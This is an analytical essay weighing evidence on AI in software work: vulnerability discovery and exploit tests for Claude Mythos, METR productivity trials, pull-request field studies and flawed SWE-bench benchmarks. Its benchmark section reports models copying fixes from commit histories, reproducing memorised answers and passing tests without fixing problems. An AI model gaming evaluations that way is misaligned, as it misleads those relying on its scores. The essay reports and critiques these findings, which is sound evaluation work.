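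Sceptics noticed that Mozilla's security notice for Firefox 150 listed only 41 CVEs and credited Claude with three. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* concluded that the remaining findings were less severe problems, general hardening or bugs that nobody could directly exploit. But Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

The confusion comes from how Mozilla assigns CVEs. A flaw reported from outside normally gets its own CVE, but Mozilla groups all the bugs its own staff find into a few shared entries. Firefox 150 had three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. They include all 271 Mythos findings, and the total is 316 because staff also found bugs by other methods. The three CVEs credited to Claude are for separate bugs that Anthropic had reported earlier. The notice from Mozilla (2026) now has 43 entries rather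 than 41, probably because Mozilla added two later. So the 271 findings were not reduced to 41, and the number of CVEs doesn't show how many bugs Mythos found.

Mozilla rates a bug by the way the program crashes and generally doesn't build an exploit to check, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone could use the bug in a real attack. Firefox also runs web pages in a sandbox, an isolated process that limits what a successful attacker can reach, so most attacks need several flaws together. The curl team applies a stricter test and might have classed some of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. Different rules for what counts as a vulnerability therefore partly explain why Firefox had 271 and curl had one.

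It is also hard to say how much the model contributed. The earlier search with Opus 4.6 covered nearly 6,000 files and found 22 security bugs, so Mythos found about twelve times as many. But between the two searches, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness, adjusted its prompts and added ways to remove duplicates. They credit both better models and better techniques, though they say each new model improved every stage of the work.

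Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This limits any claim that Mythos can find bugs people can't, but it matters little to a project that wants its bugs fixed, because few projects could hire enough elite researchers to find 271 bugs in a few weeks.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos sound extraordinary, so outsiders were right to ask for evidence. The Firefox fixes show that the announcement was not only marketing. But they don't refute Stenberg's narrower claim that Mythos is not far ahead of other AI tools, because the published figures don't include a comparable test of another model on the same code.

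### "Finding bugs is not the bottleneck"

People who defend networks often reply that they already know about more flaws than they can fix. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued that finding flaws was no longer the main bottleneck. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) welcomed the number of vulnerabilities found, but called it odd that almost none had a patch and objected to Anthropic's "trust us".

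Anthropic agrees about the bottleneck. Its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, attributes it to a shortage of people to check reports and to write and install fixes. Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Coopersmith (2026) copied the headline figures from Anthropic's public count to a security mailing list on 23 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and The Decoder described the rest. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had updated the count to include findings by all its models.

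| Stage, open-source projects only | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In both months the reported total includes many findings that went straight to maintainers without outside review, 1,129 in May and 3,225 in November.

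By May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 findings reported to them, or 6%. The Decoder wrote that they had patched only 0.4%, because it counted all 23,019 candidates as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anybody has checked it. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of a much larger number of reported findings.

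Many of the reports were recent, so these percentages understate the share of flaws that maintainers will eventually fix. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. Anthropic may have missed some fixes, and some of the unreviewed reports may have been wrong and needed none. Still, the pace of fixes is slow given the usual convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery.

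Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, which suggests faster patching than the figures from May do. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out those that take the longest to patch.

Delays also occur before maintainers hear about a flaw. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. After a patch comes out, many users take months to install it.

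The May update suggests that Mythos overrates the severity of flaws more often than the April results implied. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid, but only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. About 31% of the valid findings were therefore less serious than Mythos had rated them. If the 89% agreement from April had held, that share would have been about 11% at most. Based on the reviewers' results, Anthropic expected close to 3,900 serious flaws from the 6,202 that Mythos had rated as serious.

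"Valid" also covers real bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

These figures support the objection for volunteer projects. If a team can fix ten flaws a month and already knows of fifty, finding another hundred won't make it fix more. It could help the team pick the ten worst, but only if the severity ratings are accurate, and almost a third of Mythos's serious ratings were too high.

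Organisations with paid staff, by contrast, can fix large numbers of flaws. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its bugs, and Anthropic says that business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Finding flaws was still a bottleneck for these organisations, at least until they had a tool that could do it.

The objection also gives us little reason to worry less about attackers, who don't need to fix anything. An attacker who finds one usable flaw benefits at once, and for longer if the maintainers are slow to fix it.

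### "It works only in laboratories"

This objection can't be true of finding flaws, since Firefox and FreeBSD are real programs and their developers confirmed the results. It is more serious for claims about attacks, because nearly all the published evidence for those claims comes from controlled tests.

Anthropic's main figure for exploits comes from a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine. Its researchers gave Mythos and Opus 4.6 known crashes in the engine and asked them to build working exploits. Mythos succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%, and Opus 4.6 in two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that somebody had already found each crash, that the test removed Firefox's sandbox and other protections, and that nobody outside Anthropic had repeated the experiment.

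The 72% therefore doesn't mean that Mythos can break into 72% of Firefox browsers. But both models faced the same conditions, so the missing sandbox can't explain why Mythos succeeded about ninety times as often as the other model. According to Anthropic, Mythos also scored higher than the other models on two new academic benchmarks for exploits, though the company had supported their development.

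The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which simulate attacks with many steps. The institute called Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models" in its evaluation, which is reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The main limit, reported in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, was that Mythos could not reliably carry out attacks on hardened networks by itself. According to Anthropic, the institute had found by late May that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish.

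These results are consistent with each other. A model that completes a simulated attack once in ten tries can complete it, but not reliably. A company with strong defences also presents problems that a simulation may leave out, such as staff who notice an intruder and change the network during the attack.

Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, thinks this difference is decisive. In an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he described his company's research on decoys, such as fake passwords and fake database files that set off an alarm when somebody opens them. Expert human attackers took the decoys 37% of the time, and AI models 92%. In 90% of cases, he said, the models' output noted that the item might be a trap.

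Horizon3 paid for the interview and sells security products, so it benefits if companies believe that AI attackers are real but that the right defences stop them. The result may also depend heavily on the instructions. An agent told to examine everything has no reason to avoid a suspicious file unless it is also told that setting off an alarm counts as failure. Adding that instruction would be an easy way to test whether the models can't avoid traps or just weren't told to.

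If the figures are rates per decoy and each encounter is independent, they do suggest that decoys are worth having. A human attacker who meets three decoys would avoid them all 25% of the time ($0.63^3$), and an AI model would do so about 0.05% of the time ($0.08^3$). But a model would still avoid a single decoy 8% of the time, so if it attacked 20 companies with one decoy each, it would have an 81% chance of avoiding the decoy in at least one. AI makes it easy to try many targets, so some companies may still be breached even if the success rate per target is low.

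Antani also thinks the models can do harm. He regards them as a real advance in how quickly attackers can identify the flaw a new patch repairs and exploit it before everyone has installed the patch. He says about half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws already under attack remain unpatched two months after notification.

### "Only experts can use it"

Anthropic claimed the opposite in April. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked Mythos to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. But those engineers are not typical beginners, because they write software for a living and work with some of the world's most experienced users of the model.

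A journalist later provided a better test of what a beginner can do, though with other models. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes using two free AI models, one of them Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, to look for a flaw. Otto is an editor rather than a programmer, but he covers security for CyberScoop and knew roughly how the industry works. Gemini suggested what sort of software to examine, and he chose a WordPress add-on with more than 40,000 active installations.

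Otto found, tested and reported a vulnerability in six hours. An outside organisation validated it within a day, and it received a CVE. He admitted that at first he followed the models' instructions without understanding the terms.

Otto's success shows that somebody without coding experience can now find a real flaw in software that thousands of sites use, but not how often beginners succeed. A reporter who spent six hours and found nothing would probably not have published an article about it. Otto also chose a WordPress add-on because add-ons are much easier targets than Firefox or OpenBSD, so his success isn't evidence that a beginner with Mythos could find a flaw like the one in OpenBSD.

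Beginners can use these tools to find simple flaws, but projects still need experts to check the findings and fix the software. Anthropic paid six security firms to check reports, and Mozilla's engineers had to remove duplicates, judge severity and write fixes. At curl, Stenberg found that people who can find a flaw often can't tell whether it matters.

### Which objections the tests support

The best-supported objection is that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them, though it applies much more to volunteer projects than to companies that can repair their own code. The evidence gives reasonable support for doubting that Mythos could reliably attack a well-defended network in the spring of 2026, but none for doubting that it finds real flaws. The tests of small models show that Mythos isn't necessary for finding some of the flaws that made it famous, but not that small models can match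 it, especially at building exploits. Some of Anthropic's early numbers can fairly be called marketing, but marketing doesn't explain the Firefox repairs well. The claim that only experts can find flaws with AI is false for at least some simple flaws.

The most useful missing experiment would compare Mythos with cheaper models on code that no AI tool has searched before. Each model would get the same harness and budget. The project's maintainers would judge the reports without knowing which model had produced them, and record how long each took to check. In October 2026 Anthropic opened its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for a verification programme, so people outside its original partners may now be able to run such a test.

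## Measuring whether AI makes developers more productive

When a tool finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla's engineers can look at the code and confirm it. A claim that AI made a developer faster is harder to check because it depends on how long the task would have taken without AI, and the developer did the task only once.

### Two programmers' impressions

In June 2025 Thomas Ptacek, a software developer at the hosting company Fly.io, published an essay called "My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts". Willison (2025) quotes his complaint that very talented people are doing work that language models already do better, "out of spite". Ptacek argued that anyone who had failed with AI six months earlier wasn't working the way serious users now did. By his account, he gave GPT-4o the logs from a broken machine that his company had been complaining about for months, and within seconds it found that some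 of the disk's records were corrupted. He also quoted a friend who felt he was "sipping rocket fuel" and thought colleagues without AI seemed to be standing still.

Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* is a rude reply, but it makes a good argument. The blogger accepts that AI helps with tedious problems and some debugging, but argues that enthusiasts were just as certain six months earlier about the methods Ptacek now dismissed. The blogger also argues that people, including the friend, can be wrong about their own productivity without lying. Other programmers quoted in the post had more mixed experiences. One said AI fixed the biggest performance problem in an application but made an "insane decision" about error handling at the same time. Another watched an agent spend five hours failing to repair some tests.

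If enthusiasts praise every generation of tools equally, their praise is almost no evidence about the latest one. The tools may still have improved, though, and the five wasted hours are only one person's story. Ptacek's disk example is better evidence than his friend's "rocket fuel" claim because somebody could check whether the records were corrupted, but we can't tell from one quick diagnosis how much time AI saves over a month.

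### METR's trial of 2025

A month later METR published a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they already worked on. Developers described each task and predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it.

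The coin flip stopped developers from saving the easy tasks for AI. They also had to define each task before the flip, so they couldn't appear faster by splitting one job into three, as they could in a study that counts pull requests.

The participants were experts on the software they worked on. On average, they had spent five years on their project, which was ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The trial tested AI tools available from February to June 2025, mainly Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly all the developers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

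| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small or quite large. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

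The developers timed themselves, but noting how long a task took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken under other conditions, so their recorded times are more reliable than their impressions of AI's effect. Their predictions of how long individual tasks would take were fairly good, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they were wrong about how AI would change those times.

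Being allowed to use AI shouldn't slow down developers who judge well when to use it. Participants could ignore the tools, and they did in about 16% of the AI-allowed recordings that METR examined. So at least some of the slowdown probably came from using AI on tasks that it made slower. Some participants may have accepted being slower, since several said that working with AI took less effort. Others said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but it slowed them about as much as the rest.

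METR's researchers labelled screen recordings to measure how developers spent their time. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. They warn that the evidence for each is only suggestive. They add that the results don't imply that AI is useless in other settings, and that developers might see substantial gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

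Earlier trials had found such gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, and Becker and colleagues put the speed-up from AI at 56%. They point out that this task is unusual in real work and probably resembles a lot of the model's training data. The two results don't contradict each other, because a tool can speed up a small, familiar exercise and slow down an expert working in a million lines of old code.

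### What people made of the 19%

METR's staff expected people to overgeneralise the slowdown. They considered leading with the finding that developers overestimate the benefit of AI, because the evidence for it was stronger and it seemed more likely to hold elsewhere (METR, 2025). They decided the slowdown was a real result that deserved a clear statement, and put the developers' experience and the size of the projects in the main chart's title.

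Many readers dropped those details anyway. According to *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026), the version that spread through comment sections and social media was that AI slows experienced developers down.

In *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), the programmer Mike Judge recalls that he had thought AI made him about 25% faster until he read about the trial. He then compared his own tasks with and without AI. AI seemed to slow him down by a median of 21%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and he would have needed four more months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting. He could, however, rule out that AI had doubled his speed.

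Judge also checked whether other developers were producing more software. He argued that if AI had made developers as fast as claimed, there should be far more shovelware, low-quality software that people release in bulk. His charts of new apps, games, code projects and web domains were flat, and he concluded that the tools don't work. OSNews' *Vibecoding* repeated his argument and said AI programming tools don't seem to be making "anyone more productive".

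None of this evidence supports a claim about developers in general. METR's average comes from 16 people working on software they knew unusually well. Judge's own data couldn't show whether AI made one person faster or slower. His charts are more relevant to the general claim, but Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, when he thinks the tools became useful.

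Part of METR's trial took place after those months, so better tools didn't prevent a slowdown. But its participants mostly used the same editor and models, which may not be the tools Searls had in mind. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for using up-to-date tools when many studies of AI still relied on much older models. Those tools were soon outdated, so citing the 19% slowdown as a current limit repeats the mistake Bowman described.

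A fair citation of the trial would say that in early 2025, AI tools slowed down a small group of experienced developers on large projects they knew well. The trial also gives managers a good reason not to rely on developers' estimates of their own speed. If developers can report a 20% gain while AI is slowing them down, another developer's report of a 20% gain is weak evidence of a real one.

### A follow-up that developers didn't want to join

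In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed over 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the estimates in February and warned that they are unreliable.

| Group | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
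| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. But for the developers who took part twice, the estimate moved from a slowdown to a speed-up, and chance would not easily explain a change that large. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

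The main problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would forbid it for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do those tasks.

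Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference on seven of them and halves the time on the other three, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of zero. Randomly assigning the other seven to be done with or without AI makes the comparison fair only for those seven.

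METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit for these developers. It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the estimates. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they struggled to report how long each task had taken. Some produced better tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Some were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

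People also misread this result in AI's favor. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrects posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The posts cited the larger of two estimates and left out its interval and METR's warning. Refusing to work without AI is also weak evidence that it makes people faster, because they may refuse to give up a tool that only makes the work more pleasant.

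METR is considering several other designs. It could assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would also prevent developers from selecting tasks, but the work would be less like a normal job.

### Faster work and more valuable work

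Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) went back to asking people, with better questions, in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast. When METR asked about the value they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

How much AI speeds up people's work can differ from how much it raises the value of that work, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Imagine a researcher who works as usual for 39 hours of a 40-hour week, then uses AI in the last hour to build a dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 59 hours without AI, so she could say that AI made her about 1.5 times as fast. But she would never have spent 20 hours on a dashboard. If it is worth as much to her project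 as two hours of ordinary work, AI raised the value of her week by 2.5%.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, which could have made them more accurate or just more cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

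### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers can avoid both self-reports and reluctant volunteers by using a company's records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

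Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. That increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with other developers' output in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI. The rest of the gain built up as developers used it more, though productive people may also use AI more because they have more to do.

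The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, but neither result was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is plausible, but nobody assigned developers at random, so the data can't show whether it is true.

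An official target also gives people a reason to game the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which is evidence against the simplest trick, splitting work into smaller pieces. The extra lines could be padding, because AI can take more lines to do the same job. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. As He and colleagues concede, none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

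In their study, He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. These are rough measures, because a reviewer who reads less carefully will also reject less. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether those bugs were old or AI had introduced them.

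Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit developers' use of it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. He and his colleagues therefore treat their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

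Other field studies, cited by He and colleagues, found different results. One found no significant change at a public-sector organisation. Another found that 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Part of that increase may be due to workload, since an engineer with a lot of code to write will both use more AI and submit more pull requests.

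### Why much more code becomes a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It compared each developer's activity before and after adopting AI with that of a similarly active developer one year earlier. It covered tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated output of developers who adopted all three, compared with using no AI. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version that a project publishes for its users.

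| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

It would be accurate to report from this table that AI raised coding activity by 180% or that it raised releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI speeds up coding, but people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready.

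Suppose a feature takes ten hours to deliver, of which four go to writing code and six to reviewing, testing and releasing it. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, those four hours shrink to about 1.4. The feature now takes 7.4 hours, so the same people can deliver about 35% more features. In general, if writing takes a share $w$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, output rises by a factor of

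$$\frac{1}{(1-w) + w/s}$$

With $w = 0.4$, even instant writing would raise output by only 67%, because the other six hours remain. Halving the review and release time would then raise output more than any further improvement in writing.

Demirer and colleagues use a model in which people can replace a shortage of human effort with more AI output, but only to a limited degree. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do this. At zero, extra code is useless without a matching amount of review. The estimate from the GitHub data is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If AI output $X$ and human effort $H$ start at 1 and matter equally, this elasticity gives

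$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Raising $X$ to 2.8 while $H$ stays at 1 increases the final output $Y$ by 24%, and raising $X$ without limit increases it by 26%. With equal weights, which are only an illustration, more code soon adds little to output when nothing else changes.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The company relieved its bottleneck partly by reviewing code less closely, and any defects this let through may not have appeared before the study ended.

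*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. However, reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code than before on both kinds of pull request.

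Bottlenecks may not explain the whole drop from commits to releases. A project that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much into each version without publishing more often. Some of the 17-fold increase in lines could also be code that nobody needed. Demirer and colleagues can't measure software quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

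They also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have increased since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. So the increase Judge looked for had begun on some marketplaces soon after his data ended. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. If they are poor, they are the shovelware Judge was looking for, and their developers worked faster but produced little that people wanted.

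### What a share of AI-written code measures

AI companies often announce how much of their own code AI now writes. They report these figures themselves, and they sell the tools. Outsiders usually can't see whether a company counts AI-written code that someone later edited, or code that someone deleted the next day.

Researchers who measure such shares from outside get very different numbers, partly because they count different things. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-generated Python functions and estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions in American developers' code. *Comprehension Audits* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it studied, but this method misses AI-generated code that developers pasted in without saying so. In February, METR estimated that Claude Code alone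 made about 4% of GitHub commits.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of code written by AI doesn't measure productivity. If AI writes 29% of the code and people write as much as before, total output has risen by 41%, since $1/(1-0.29) \approx 1.41$. If AI only replaces code that people would have written, output hasn't risen at all. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that contributions rose by 3.6%, so most of the AI-written code in their data seems to have replaced human code.

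The same thing happened at the company with the doubling target, where AI's share was much higher. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If its developers had kept writing as many by hand as before, their output would have risen tenfold. It only doubled, so they were writing about a fifth as many by hand as in early 2025. That is a large change in how they work, and a buyer could easily mistake it for a tenfold gain.

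If a company wants its reported share of AI-written code to be informative, it should say what it counts and how it attributes code that both a person and an AI worked on. It should also publish how much each engineer delivered before and after adopting AI, and how much time others spent reviewing that work.

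## Judging AI-written software by benchmarks, merged code and large showpiece projects

A company can count its AI-written code without knowing how much of it works. Coding benchmarks are more informative because they run tests on the code, but the tests can be wrong, and maintainers may reject code that passes them. Some developers have tried to convince doubters by having AI agents build very large projects, such as a web browser.

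### How SWE-bench scores a model

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is an issue, such as a bug, that somebody reported and a developer fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The others already pass and should still pass after the patch, which catches patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

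The tests come from the same pull requests as the human fixes and were written to check those fixes, so they may reject a correct patch that works differently. This can make a model's score too low. The projects are also public, so a model may have seen the problems and their fixes in training. Such contamination can make its score too high.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad problems from SWE-bench by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, but abandoned this version too in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

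In one of the faulty problems, the developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the tests require it, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another, the developer fixed three issues at once, and the tests check all three even though the model is given a description of only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so models may have had few fair problems left to solve. The audit can't show how often the tests accept a wrong patch, because OpenAI looked only at problems that its model tended to fail.

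OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the description, but the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This is good evidence that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it.

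The two errors can cancel out and leave a score that looks reasonable. Let $b$ be the share of faulty problems, $a$ the model's success rate on sound problems and $m$ its success rate on faulty ones, which it can pass only by memory or luck. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-b)\,a + b\,m$$

With $b$ at 16.4%, a model that solves 90% of the sound problems and has memorised nothing scores 75%. A model that solves only 80% of the sound problems, but remembers what the tests require in half of the faulty ones, also scores 75%. A buyer who looked only at the scores would think the models were equally good.

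OpenAI sells coding models that compete on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But it was criticising a test it had put together itself, and it published examples that anyone can check.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, then audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents reviewed the tasks, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

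The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models must have been passing many of the broken tasks, because no model could score above 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. An 80.3% score means about 587 passes, and at most 531 of the tasks were sound, so at least 56 passes came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

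Models could also look up some answers instead of remembering them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

Part of the rise was real. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, those tasks would account for at most 34 of the 57 points. At least 23 points came from tasks that the reviewers didn't judge broken. Copying and contamination may explain part of that remainder, but OpenAI didn't report how much.

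### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Even if the tests were perfect and the model had never seen the problems, a patch that passed could ignore the project's conventions or be hard to read, and its author would have to revise it before a maintainer merged it. METR (2026) measured how often this happens by asking maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

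METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The AI-written patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

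The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted, so their rejection of an AI patch is weaker evidence against it than it seems. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score fell by 24 percentage points (35 without the adjustment) when METR used the maintainers' verdicts instead of the tests.

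Some of the rejected patches only needed tidying, but others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 got barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer failed the tests and more were rejected only for poor code quality. A count of merged patches would not show that improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality.

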